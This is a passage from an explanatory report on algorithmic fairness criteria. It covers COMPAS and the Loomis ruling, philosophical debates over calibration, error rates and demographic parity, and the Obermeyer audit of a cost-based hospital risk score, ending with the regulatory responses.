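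The estimates are probably affected by ProPublica's data error too. The study has 3,377 defendants, the same as the number of Black and white defendants in ProPublica's violent-crime file, which Barenstein says has the same flaw. It isn't clear how much this would change a relative figure like 7%. I would treat the estimates as good evidence that the trade-off was real, but weak evidence of its exact size.

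### Rearrest is not reoffending

Everyone in this dispute used arrest as the target label. Police fail to arrest some people who reoffend and arrest some who have done nothing. The label is therefore biased if police are more likely to catch offenders in one group.

Suppose that half the people in each of two groups reoffend. Police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in Group A and 60% of those in Group B, and nobody else. A tool flags 70% of reoffenders and 30% of other people in both groups. Judged on actual reoffending, it meets demographic parity, predictive parity and equalized odds all at once. An auditor who has only arrest records sees something else:

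| | Actual reoffending, both groups | Arrest records, A | Arrest records, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Flagged | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 37% | 41% |
| Success rate of the flags | 70% | 56% | 42% |

The auditor would report that the tool overstates Group B's risk. A developer who then recalibrated the scores on arrests would raise Group A's scores relative to Group B's, even though the groups behave identically. Only the demographic parity result is unaffected, because it doesn't use the label.

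The Broward data can't show how much of the gap in arrest rates reflects behaviour and how much reflects policing. Flores and colleagues say at one point that the rates describe both defendants and the criminal justice system, which seems right to me. But they later treat the difference in average scores as mostly showing "true differences in the likelihood of recidivism", which arrest data alone can't establish. The same doubt applies to ProPublica's false positives, since some of the people it counted as wrongly flagged may have reoffended without an arrest.

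### What *Loomis* required

The Wisconsin Supreme Court decided *Loomis* in July 2016, two months after ProPublica published its analysis of COMPAS. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales, and the trial judge mentioned the assessment when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that using the scores in sentencing violated due process because Northpointe kept its method secret, the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and they took gender into account.

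He lost. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores but restricted how they do so:

- A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be.
- The scores may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community.
- The judge must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence.
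- Any presentence report with COMPAS scores must carry a written list of cautions.

One caution is that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk. Other cautions are that Northpointe keeps its weights secret, that nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population, and that users must keep monitoring and updating such tools. In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that a court may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

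The ruling did not require Northpointe to disclose its method, or Wisconsin to finish a validation study before judges saw more scores. It also set no fairness criterion. Bradley cited ProPublica's error rates, noted that Northpointe disputed them, and said the court was in no position to judge the research. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, and his argument about group traits concerned gender, not race. A judge who reads the caution about minority offenders cannot tell from it whether the concern is about error rates or about what a score means.

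The court did come close to choosing a criterion when it considered gender. It reasoned that a tool that ignores the difference between men's and women's reoffending rates will misclassify both, so using gender makes the scores more accurate. This is essentially an argument for calibration. The problem the court described appears in Broward County, where ProPublica found that 61% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women with the same rating.

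### Validation rules for risk tools today

The Broward scores are more than a decade old and are weak evidence of how any tool performs in 2026. Some places have also made their rules on testing such tools more specific. At the time of *Loomis*, Ohio's statute required its corrections department to select a "validated" tool, but that word does not by itself require comparing groups.

California's Senate Bill 36, enacted in 2019, requires pretrial services agencies that use a risk tool to validate it at least every three years. They must measure how accurately the tool predicts missed court dates and new offences, as well as any disparate effect or bias by gender, race or ethnicity. The law doesn't name a fairness metric, so an agency that validates its tool in 2026 still has to choose between comparing error rates, as ProPublica did, and comparing predictive value, as Northpointe did.

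Federal law is more definite, although it covers a prison tool and not a pretrial one. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department each year to review its risk assessment system for federal prisoners and compare recidivism rates among similarly classified prisoners from different demographic groups. That is a calibration test, the same comparison Flores and colleagues made with the low, medium and high labels in Broward.

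## Arguments over which criterion shows unfairness

The mathematics shows only that ProPublica's comparison and the First Step Act's conflict, so choosing between them takes a moral argument. Much of the debate is about whether fairness requires a given criterion. A single fair tool that fails the criterion is enough to show that fairness does not require it.

### Coins, rooms and calibration

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, built such a counterexample from weighted coins. Each person receives a random coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and goes at random to Room A or Room B. An algorithm then predicts who will flip heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Hedden considers the algorithm perfectly fair because it ignores the room and uses the one fact that matters, and no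 other method could be expected to do better.

Suppose that in Room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In Room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land in exact proportion to their labels, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (people who flip heads) | 10 of 20 = 50% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| Predicted to flip heads | 12 of 20 = 60% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
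| True positive rate | 9 of 10 = 90% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| Correct among those predicted heads | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |

The algorithm fails equalized odds, predictive parity and demographic parity, although its impact ratio of 0.83 would pass a four-fifths test. The impossibility theorems can't explain these failures, because the base rates are equal. The rooms differ in how predictable their coins are. Room A's coins have probabilities of heads far from 0.5, so the algorithm makes fewer mistakes there.

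Hedden tests eleven criteria from the literature this way, and ten of them fail. Calibration within groups can't fail here, since every score is the coin's true chance. Passing the test is therefore no argument for calibration, so Hedden gives a separate one. If a score of 0.6 meant one probability in Room A and another in Room B, anyone using the scores would have to read them differently depending on the room, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. Calibration may be necessary for fairness but is probably not sufficient, and the argument covers only predictions, not the decisions people base on them.

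Calibration can also require a tool to use the protected trait. In a variant of the example, the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that Room A's coins land heads 10% of the time and Room B's 30%. The only calibrated method then scores people by their room. Hedden would rather give up blindness to group membership than calibration. COMPAS raises the same problem. Corbett-Davies and Goel report in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that women who score 7 reoffend about as often as men who score 5.

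### Replies to Hedden

One published reply, *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023), summarises a paper by Hertweck and three colleagues which argues that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label is a fact about that coin, whereas an applicant's credit score is based on how other, similar applicants behaved. A criterion that fairness does not require for coins might still be required when a tool assesses people using other people's records.

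Hedden anticipated part of this. He says the argument also works if the scores describe real people's risk of default or reoffending and someone then assigns those people to rooms at random. But he grants that race and sex differ from room membership because they have been the basis of oppression and influence the features that a tool uses. The coin example shows that some predictions can be fair without equal error rates, but it doesn't settle whether this is true of the predictions that mandated audits cover. Anyone who thinks those predictions require equal error rates still has to explain why.

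Other critics doubt that even calibration is necessary for fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary hiring we do not think a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias, and sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently. Suppose an interview is equally good at spotting competent people in two groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. If the groups have different base rates, the success rate among people who pass will also differ, as in repair (b) of the hiring example, where the rates were 70% and 50%. Few people would call the interviewer biased for that reason alone. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, hold that a breach of calibration between groups is unfair in some cases but not in others.

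An auditor who shows that a score is calibrated by race and by sex has not shown that it "means the same thing" for everyone, because calibration also depends on which groups the auditor compares. Suppose 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 white men all receive a score of 50%, and the outcome occurs for 60 of the Black women, 40 of the Black men, 40 of the white women and 60 of the white men. The score is calibrated by sex and by race, because half of each sex and half of each race have the outcome. Yet a Black woman with this score has a 60% chance of the outcome and a Black man has a 40% chance. Everyone belongs to many such overlapping groups, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated within all of them.

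One technical response is to replace calibration with a weaker condition. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, define a condition called Spanning, which every calibrated score meets. Unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. If Spanning keeps what people value in calibration, the conflict is less severe than it looks, but whether it does is a moral question that the proof doesn't settle.

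### How a calibrated lender can discriminate

Most people who think calibration is necessary agree that it does not rule out discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel show this with redlining, the illegal practice of refusing people loans because of their neighborhood. A bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants can score everyone by neighborhood and ignore income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same neighborhood default equally often, the scores are still calibrated.

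In a version with numbers, the bank lends to anyone whose default risk is below 10%, and it has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants. In the north of the city 5% of applicants default, and in the south 20% do. Half of the southern applicants of each race have steady incomes and default 8% of the time, and the other half default 32% of the time.

| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
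| Live in the north (5% default) | 200 | 800 |
| Live in the south, steady income (8%) | 400 | 100 |
| Live in the south, no steady income (32%) | 400 | 100 |
| Approved on neighborhood alone | 200 | 800 |
| Approved on neighborhood and income | 600 | 900 |

The bank's scores pass a calibration test whether or not they use income. But when the bank ignores income, it turns away 400 creditworthy Black applicants and 100 creditworthy white ones, and the impact ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.25. Corbett-Davies and Goel see these refusals as discrimination rather than ordinary caution because the bank also loses money on them. They add that an inexperienced developer could unintentionally do the same damage by leaving out a useful variable.

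Reporting risk in broad categories creates another loophole. A developer can set a lower cut-off for "high risk" for one group, and the reoffending rate among people labelled high risk can still be the same in both groups if the first group has more people far above the cut-off. Some members of the first group will then be in jail while equally risky members of the other go free. The yearly comparison under the First Step Act uses such categories and might not reveal this, so an auditor also needs the underlying scores and the cut-offs.

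A pass on calibration is also weak evidence of fairness, because a model can pass without any effort to make it fair. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that, in many settings, training a model only for accuracy leaves it calibrated by group. They also prove that the closer such a model comes to the best possible accuracy, the more it violates equalized odds and demographic parity. Good calibration may therefore show only that the developer trained the model competently on the variables it had.

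### Error rates as a reason for suspicion

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that calibration and predictive parity measure the wrong thing, because they concern what to believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns how to act. A juror who is 75% sure that a defendant threw a punch should acquit in a criminal trial but find the same defendant liable in a civil one. The evidence is the same, but the verdicts differ because of how bad each kind of mistake would be.

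She uses the example of an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's to make the same point about groups. Whether the exam is unfair to men depends on whether its errors give them higher or lower grades than they deserve, which can't be determined from the unequal accuracy alone.

Hellman compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group, and calls it error ratio parity when the ratios are equal. This is a weaker requirement than equalized odds, because one group can have higher rates of both errors as long as the ratio is the same. The ratio seems to show how a decision-maker weighs the two errors against each other. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer, and a court that applied his ratio only to white defendants would be discriminating.

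In her worked example, a positive test result is right about 75% of the time for each of two groups, the Greens and the Blues. The false positive rate is 59% for the Greens and 8% for the Blues, while the false negative rate is 9% for the Greens and 58% for the Blues. The test looks as if someone designed it to avoid missing Greens, even if that meant wrongly flagging many of them, and to avoid wrongly flagging Blues.

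Hellman concedes that this appearance can mislead. The hiring tool from the earlier example has an error-rate ratio of 2.25 for Group A (36% to 16%) and 0.16 for Group B (9% to 53%), yet its employer applies the same cut-off to everyone. Error rates cover everyone in a group, including people whose evidence pointed strongly one way or the other, so they can't directly show how a decision-maker weighs mistakes in a close case.

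She still sees a use for the measure. A large difference shows how heavily a gap in base rates burdens people, and gives the organisation reason to check the accuracy of its data more carefully than usual. It is also a reason to ask whether the tool is "compounding injustice", meaning that it uses the results of past mistreatment to justify treating the same people worse now. A parole board that marks down prisoners who were abused as children, because such prisoners reoffend more often, may compound injustice even if its predictions are accurate. A score may do the same if it counts low educational attainment against people who went to inferior schools.

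The choice of measure also depends on whose interests count. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that a criminal justice tool should be judged by its harms and benefits for a minority group as a whole, including potential victims of crime, who often belong to the same group as the offender. Hellman compares only the people the tool scores. Under Huq's approach, a high false positive rate might be acceptable if the same community gains enough safety, but an auditor can't measure that gain from scores and outcomes alone.

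### Infra-marginality

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness at all. Suppose grading in two sections of a class has false positive rates of 10% and 40%, but students in both face the same 20% risk of a wrong grade. A student who wants only to avoid a wrong grade would have no reason to prefer the section with the lower false positive rate.

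Wanting to belong to the group with the lower false positive rate makes sense only for defendants who are certain they won't reoffend but know nothing else about themselves. COMPAS doesn't use race as an input, so the same person with the same record and answers would get the same score in either group.

The statistical problem behind this argument is called infra-marginality. Comparing people near the cut-off, or "at the margin", shows whether a decision-maker holds two groups to the same standard. Error rates also depend on people far from the cut-off, so they can change even when no one's treatment changes.

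Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of police who start to enforce minor drug laws mainly against Black people. The new defendants have a low risk of violence, so the court releases them all. In the following numbers, the court detains anyone with a risk above 50%:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, at 60% risk | 50 people | 50 people |
| Released, at 20% risk | 50 people | 50 people |
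| Released, at 10% risk (new drug arrests) | none | 100 people |
| Would not offend | 20 + 40 = 60 | 20 + 40 + 90 = 150 |
| Of these, detained | 20 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 13% |

The police have arrested 100 more people and the court treats every original defendant as before, but the group's false positive rate has fallen by more than half. An auditor comparing this group with one whose rate was 13% all along would report that the disparity had disappeared.

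Forcing error rates to match can also harm people. Starting from a cut-off of 25% risk of violence in the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that equal false positive rates would require a stricter cut-off of 17% for white defendants and a looser one of 31% for Black defendants. A developer could instead keep one cut-off and make the rates match by discarding information about Black defendants until their scores were barely better than random. The Black defendants still in jail would then be there largely through bad luck.

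Infra-marginality is a serious objection to using equalized odds as a definition of fairness, but it depends on the risk estimates being sound. A single cut-off holds everyone to the same standard only if a score of 25% means the same chance, in both groups, of the outcome the decision-maker cares about. In the redlining example, the bank applied one cut-off to everyone, but the scores were unfair. The same problem arises if the label is biased, as arrest records may be. Infra-marginality shows that comparing error rates can neither prove discrimination nor rule it out.

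### The case for demographic parity

Few people defend demographic parity as a requirement for every prediction. Hedden notes that an algorithm that predicted every outcome correctly would violate it whenever base rates differ between groups, and presumably would not be unfair for that reason alone. The case for demographic parity is strongest where the recorded outcomes are untrustworthy, because selection rates can be compared without them. Another argument is that if jobs, loans and education lead to other goods, a group that rarely receives them falls further behind, however accurate each decision is.

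In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) similarly criticises the other criteria. He argues that most definitions of bias treat it as a departure from profit maximisation, so they reflect the interests of the decision-maker instead of those of disadvantaged groups. Part of the complaint against the redlining bank, that it gave up good business, fits this description. Kasy wants research to measure how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between groups and within them. That goal would support collecting selection rates but not necessarily equalising them, because a loan can harm a borrower who defaults.

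The main objection to requiring equal selection rates is that groups sometimes differ in qualifications that matter. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, give the example of a model that predicts physical strength, which would become useless if it had to give men and women equal results. Equal selection rates are also easy to achieve unfairly. An employer could interview men carefully and hire the best 20%, then hire 20% of women at random, and the impact ratio would be a perfect 1. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* describes the four-fifths rule as a crude test that will often flag practices that need no further scrutiny and miss others that do.

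Defenders reply that a difference in qualifications may itself come from discrimination. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, offer a way to make this reply precise. They separate the quality that a decision-maker cares about, which they call the construct, from what anyone can observe. A college may care about an applicant's grit but see only answers to a survey. An employer may care about knowledge of the job but see only years of experience. Fairness, on their definition, means that people who are close in the construct receive similar decisions. Since nobody can observe the construct, checking this takes an assumption, and they describe two:

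- "What you see is what you get": the observations reflect the construct accurately, or nearly so.
- "We're all equal": the groups have similar abilities for the task, so a gap in the observations comes from bias in how they arose.

An audit file cannot show which assumption is true, because both concern something the file does not contain. The reply about past discrimination may mean that the measured gap is false, for instance because prejudiced managers gave good workers poor reviews. Correcting for it would then make hiring more accurate. Or the reply may mean that the gap is real but unjust, because one group had worse schools. Equal selection rates would then require the employer to help remedy an injustice that others committed. Friedler and colleagues raise this issue when they ask at what point in a person's life a college should measure ability. People may be equal at birth and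 unequal at 18, so someone can accept "we're all equal" about potential and reject it about present skill.

Yeom and Tschantz connect these assumptions to the criteria through what they call disparity amplification, which occurs when the gap in a tool's selection rates is larger than the true gap in the construct. If the groups are equal, the true gap is zero, so avoiding amplification requires demographic parity. If the observations are accurate, the true gap is the gap in base rates. Equalized odds then prevents amplification because it keeps the selection gap from exceeding the base-rate gap, which predictive parity does not guarantee.

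The hiring tool, for example, has predictive parity, but it selects 60% of Group A and 20% of Group B. That gap of 40 points is twice the 20-point difference in base rates. Yeom and Tschantz also allow for intermediate assumptions that the data are partly biased. If half of the 20-point difference came from prejudiced reviews, the true difference would be 10 points. The tool amplifies disparity under any of these assumptions, unless the reviews understate how much the groups differ. An auditor could report this amplification without deciding how far to trust the reviews.

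People still disagree about whether amplification is unfair. Suppose everyone in Group A has a 51% chance of success, everyone in Group B has a 49% chance, and the employer's cut-off is 50%. The scores are calibrated and everyone faces the same cut-off, but the tool selects all of Group A and none of Group B. Someone who judges fairness at the margin would find nothing wrong, while someone worried about amplification would object that a two-point difference led to the exclusion of all of Group B. Both could reasonably ask whether the employer had any information to distinguish between individuals, since such uniform scores suggest that it knew very little about them.

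### What a failed test tells an auditor

Writers who disagree about the right criterion largely agree that a failed test is a reason to look further. Hedden accepts that violating any of the ten criteria he rejects may be some initial evidence of unfairness. Hellman treats unequal error ratios as a reason for suspicion. Yeom and Tschantz regard a failed test as a starting point for investigation, and warn that forcing the numbers to match would treat "the symptom rather than the cause".

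| Failed criterion | A possible innocent explanation | A possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Too few people at some scores | The model misses a factor that works differently in one group |
| Equalized odds | One group has more people far from the cut-off | A different cut-off, poorer information or a biased label for one group |
| Demographic parity | A real difference in something the job requires | An unnecessary requirement, or a measure that understates one group's ability |

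An auditor who has the scores can often test the innocent explanation. For equalized odds, the auditor can calculate the error rates that a single cut-off would produce if every score were accurate, and compare them with the actual rates. In the hiring example the rates match exactly, so the employer has not applied a secret second cut-off. The match does not explain why 600 people in Group A score high and only 200 in Group B do. The cause could be a real difference between the groups, a variable that the developer left out, or reviews by prejudiced managers. The confusion matrix alone cannot separate these causes, so the auditor has to look at how the developer built the model and who wrote the reviews.

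The auditor's assumptions also belong in the report. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023) argue in *FairnessLab* that each standard criterion rests on moral assumptions that audits usually leave unstated, and that no single criterion suits every context. Their audit software makes the user answer questions such as how much each decision helps or harms the people affected, which groups to compare, and whether the goal is equality or the best result for the worst-off group. They propose publishing the answers and the reasons for them, so that outsiders can challenge them. For the hiring tool, the auditor would have to state whether they trusted the managers' reviews, and why.

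## The hospital risk score: calibrated on cost, not on health

An auditor of the hiring tool cannot check the managers' reviews against how well people really worked. Researchers could make that kind of check on a real tool in US health care, because hospitals record both medical costs, which the tool predicted, and illness, which costs were meant to stand for. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited a commercial score used to pick patients for extra care in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The score was well calibrated by race for costs but badly miscalibrated for illness.

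### How the score chose patients

High-risk care management programs give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems want to enroll the patients who would benefit most. Predicting benefit is hard because it means comparing a patient's future with and without the program, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most and use a tool to predict need. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

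This tool used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically identified everyone who scored above the 97th percentile for its program. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enroll them.

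Cost was a conventional target label. Insurers already record it, and one aim of the programs is to reduce it. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used tools of this kind by how well they predicted cost.

### Data that few auditors get

Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital that used the tool, and had no contact with the manufacturer until they finished their analysis. They obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They also had the tool's inputs, knew what it predicted, and could link each score to insurance claims and to medical records with laboratory results.

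Unlike an employer, the hospital had outcomes for people the tool did not select. Enrollment could have changed patients' health and distorted the comparison, but the researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect. The medical records also let them test the score against patients' health, not just the costs it was trained to predict. If the manufacturer had given an auditor only scores, race and costs, the auditor could have run a calibration test correctly and found no problem.

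### Equal costs, unequal illness

Because cost and illness are quantities rather than yes-or-no outcomes, a calibration test here compares each group's average outcome at the same score.

| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the predicted year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the predicted year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
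| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Costs differed by 3% or 4%, but Black patients at the automatic cut-off had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients with the same score.

Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, on average, than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but insured people may still lack transport or time off work, distrust doctors, or receive worse treatment from them. The study does not measure how much each factor contributed. Whatever the cause, a tool that predicts cost accurately will give Black patients lower scores, on average, than equally ill white patients.

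This is label choice bias, which the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* defines as a mismatch between the ideal target and the biased proxy that an algorithm predicts (quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, 2021). Leaving race out of the inputs, as this manufacturer did, does not remove this bias.

To measure the effect on enrollment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows how large the gap in illness was, but a better tool would not necessarily reach 46.5%, because the simulation used illnesses from the year the score was supposed to predict, which no tool can know in advance.

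### How one score passes and fails the same test

In this example, the tool predicts every patient's spending exactly, so only the label matters. Groups A and B each have 1,000 patients. Each chronic condition leads to $4,000 of spending a year in Group A and $3,000 in Group B. The hospital enrolls everyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000.

| Chronic conditions | Cost, A | Cost, B | Patients, A | Patients, B |
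|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | Up to $8,000 | Up to $6,000 | 900 | 780 |
| 3 | $12,000 | $9,000 | 60 | 100 |
| 4 | $16,000 | $12,000 | 40 | 120 |

An auditor who tests the score against cost would proceed as follows:

1. Take everyone with a score of $12,000. That is 60 people in Group A and 120 in Group B.
2. Look up what they cost. The answer is $12,000 in both groups, and the same check succeeds at every other score.
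3. Report that the tool is calibrated.

The auditor could add that the tool meets equalized odds and predictive parity, since it selects every high-cost patient and nobody else. This is the perfect-prediction exception in the Kleinberg theorem.

Now suppose the auditor repeats the test with chronic conditions as the outcome:

1. Take the same 180 people.
2. Count their conditions. The Group A patients have three each and the Group B patients have four.
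3. Report that the tool is not calibrated.

According to the second report, the cut-off lets someone in Group A into the program with three conditions, while someone in Group B needs four. As a result, the hospital leaves out 100 people in Group B who are as ill as 60 people it enrolls from Group A.

Both tests used the same definition of calibration, but one measured cost and the other measured illness. Better engineering can't produce a score that passes both, because a score calibrated on illness would fail on cost. Patients with three conditions would all get the same score, but those in Group A would cost $12,000 and those in Group B $9,000. Someone therefore has to decide whether the program is meant to address illness or cost before a test of calibration, equalized odds or predictive parity is meaningful.

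### What the other criteria would have found

Demographic parity fails to detect that the hospital is underserving Group B, even though it uses no label and so was unaffected by biased arrest records in the COMPAS example. The example tool selects 10% of Group A and 12% of Group B, so its impact ratio is 0.83. It passes a four-fifths test, and the small gap seems to favor Group B.

In the real data, Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically identified, so the white selection rate was 0.63 times the Black rate. A four-fifths test would have flagged adverse impact against white patients. If the hospital had closed the gap in illness, as in the simulation, the ratio would have fallen to 0.16. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would have identified the wrong group as disadvantaged. If the hospital had then equalized the rates, it would have removed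 sick Black patients from the program.

The result of a conditional demographic parity test would have depended on which patients it compared. Comparing Black and white patients with the same illnesses would have shown that Black patients were less likely to qualify. Comparing patients with the same past spending could have hidden this gap, because spending was the proxy that introduced the bias.

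Error rates would have depended on the label in the same way. In the example, the score makes no errors in either group when the label is cost. If the label is instead having at least three conditions, the true positive rate is 100% in Group A and 55% in Group B, so an equalized odds test with a health label detects the problem. In a real hospital, the test might understate the problem because of infra-marginality, since Black patients with three or more conditions may be sicker on average than white patients in that range.

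Even with the right label, an auditor can choose an unhelpful criterion. The example tool satisfies predictive parity on health, because everyone it selects in either group has at least three conditions. But predictive parity covers only the people the tool selects, and in a program that offers help, the people left out are the ones who have reason to complain.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data. All three used the same method and left out race, but each predicted a different label. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. The impact ratios are calculated from the Black shares, assuming the test sample had the same racial mix as the full sample.

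| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share | Impact ratio, white to Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% | 0.83 |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% | 0.51 |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% | 0.37 |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubles the Black share of the selected patients. Those patients account for 12.1% of costs instead of 16.5%, which is a drawback for a hospital that mainly wants to control spending. The four-fifths rule would again give the wrong result, passing the model that predicts total cost and failing the one that predicts illness.

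Human review is a common safeguard in laws on automated decisions, but here doctors did little to make up for the score's use of cost as its label. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference is not statistically significant. If the hospital had chosen the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level, the figure would have been 26.9%.

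After finishing the study, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

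"Bias" in that figure means excess illness at the same score, so the 84% doesn't measure error rates or enrollment. The figure also comes from an experiment. The researchers hoped the manufacturer would use a better label in a future version, but they did not report on a version in use. The experiment is still strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap, because the researchers changed little else.

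A recent re-audit supports the same explanation. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used a public synthetic dataset that the original researchers had generated from the hospital's records. They converted the score into a prediction of each patient's number of chronic conditions. On average it looked accurate, predicting 1.35 conditions against 1.36 in the data, but it underpredicted Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than white patients'. The gap had two sources:

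- The score underpredicted illness for everyone in a group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions. That group held 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of white patients'.
- Within that group, the score still underpredicted more for Black patients, by 0.61 conditions.

A model trained on health instead of cost had an overall racial gap of only 0.13. The cost-trained model also overpredicted women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which an audit of race alone would have missed. These results help explain the mechanism, but because the data are synthetic, they can't show how any hospital's tool performs in 2026.

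Modenesi and colleagues also audited APACHE IVa, a score that predicts deaths in intensive care. It predicted that 11.0% of patients would die, when 8.1% did, but they detected no gap between Black and white patients. They could not test for a gap between Hispanic and white patients because most of the Hispanic patients were treated at too few hospitals.

### Health records are biased too

Replacing cost with illness may only swap one biased label for another. A count of chronic conditions includes only those that a doctor has recorded, and people who see doctors less often have fewer chances of a diagnosis. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) demonstrates the problem with a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed diabetes. The model underestimates risk in every racial group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, when it is judged against a measure that adds blood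 test results. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023), which reanalyzes the public version of the hospital data, also calls chronic conditions an imperfect target.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't justify using cost as the label. If doctors underdiagnose Black patients, the true gap in illness at a given score is larger than 26%. The hospital's figures offer some evidence of underdiagnosis, since Black patients had fewer outpatient visits per year than white patients (4.3 against 4.9). But they also had more emergency visits, where doctors record diagnoses too, so the recorded diagnoses probably, though not certainly, understate the gap.

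Blood pressure readings and blood tests are useful here because they don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis, though they exist only for patients who have been tested. They agreed with the diagnosis counts, and several measures with different faults are more convincing together than any one alone. An auditor can therefore test a score against two or more outcomes that reach the record in different ways, and state which way each is likely to err. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* begins with the related question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

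Sometimes a developer has only the proxy to train on. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) trained simple and complex models to predict cost in the public hospital data, and judged them by how well they identified patients with at least three chronic diseases. It found that leaving out some predictors can make such a tool both more accurate and more equitable. The choice of inputs can therefore reduce the damage from a poor label, but checking that it did still requires a better outcome measure for at least a sample of patients.

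### What regulators did

The published study did not name the tool or its maker. On October 25, 2019, New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth Group about the tool, Impact Pro, which its subsidiary Optum had developed. GovTech reported that the officials told the company to show that the tool was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. They called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*.

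That demand did not specify a test. If the regulators had accepted cost as the outcome, the company could truthfully have answered that the score was calibrated by race. The regulators probably would not have accepted it, since MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019) quotes an objection to "relying on historic spending".

The federal government later wrote a rule for such tools under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The rule, *45 C.F.R. § 92.210*, forbids hospitals, insurers and other covered organizations from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to mitigate the risk of discrimination from their use. These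 last two duties took effect in May 2025. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* notes that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) interprets the rule to cover risk assessment and eligibility tools, so a care management score would probably qualify.

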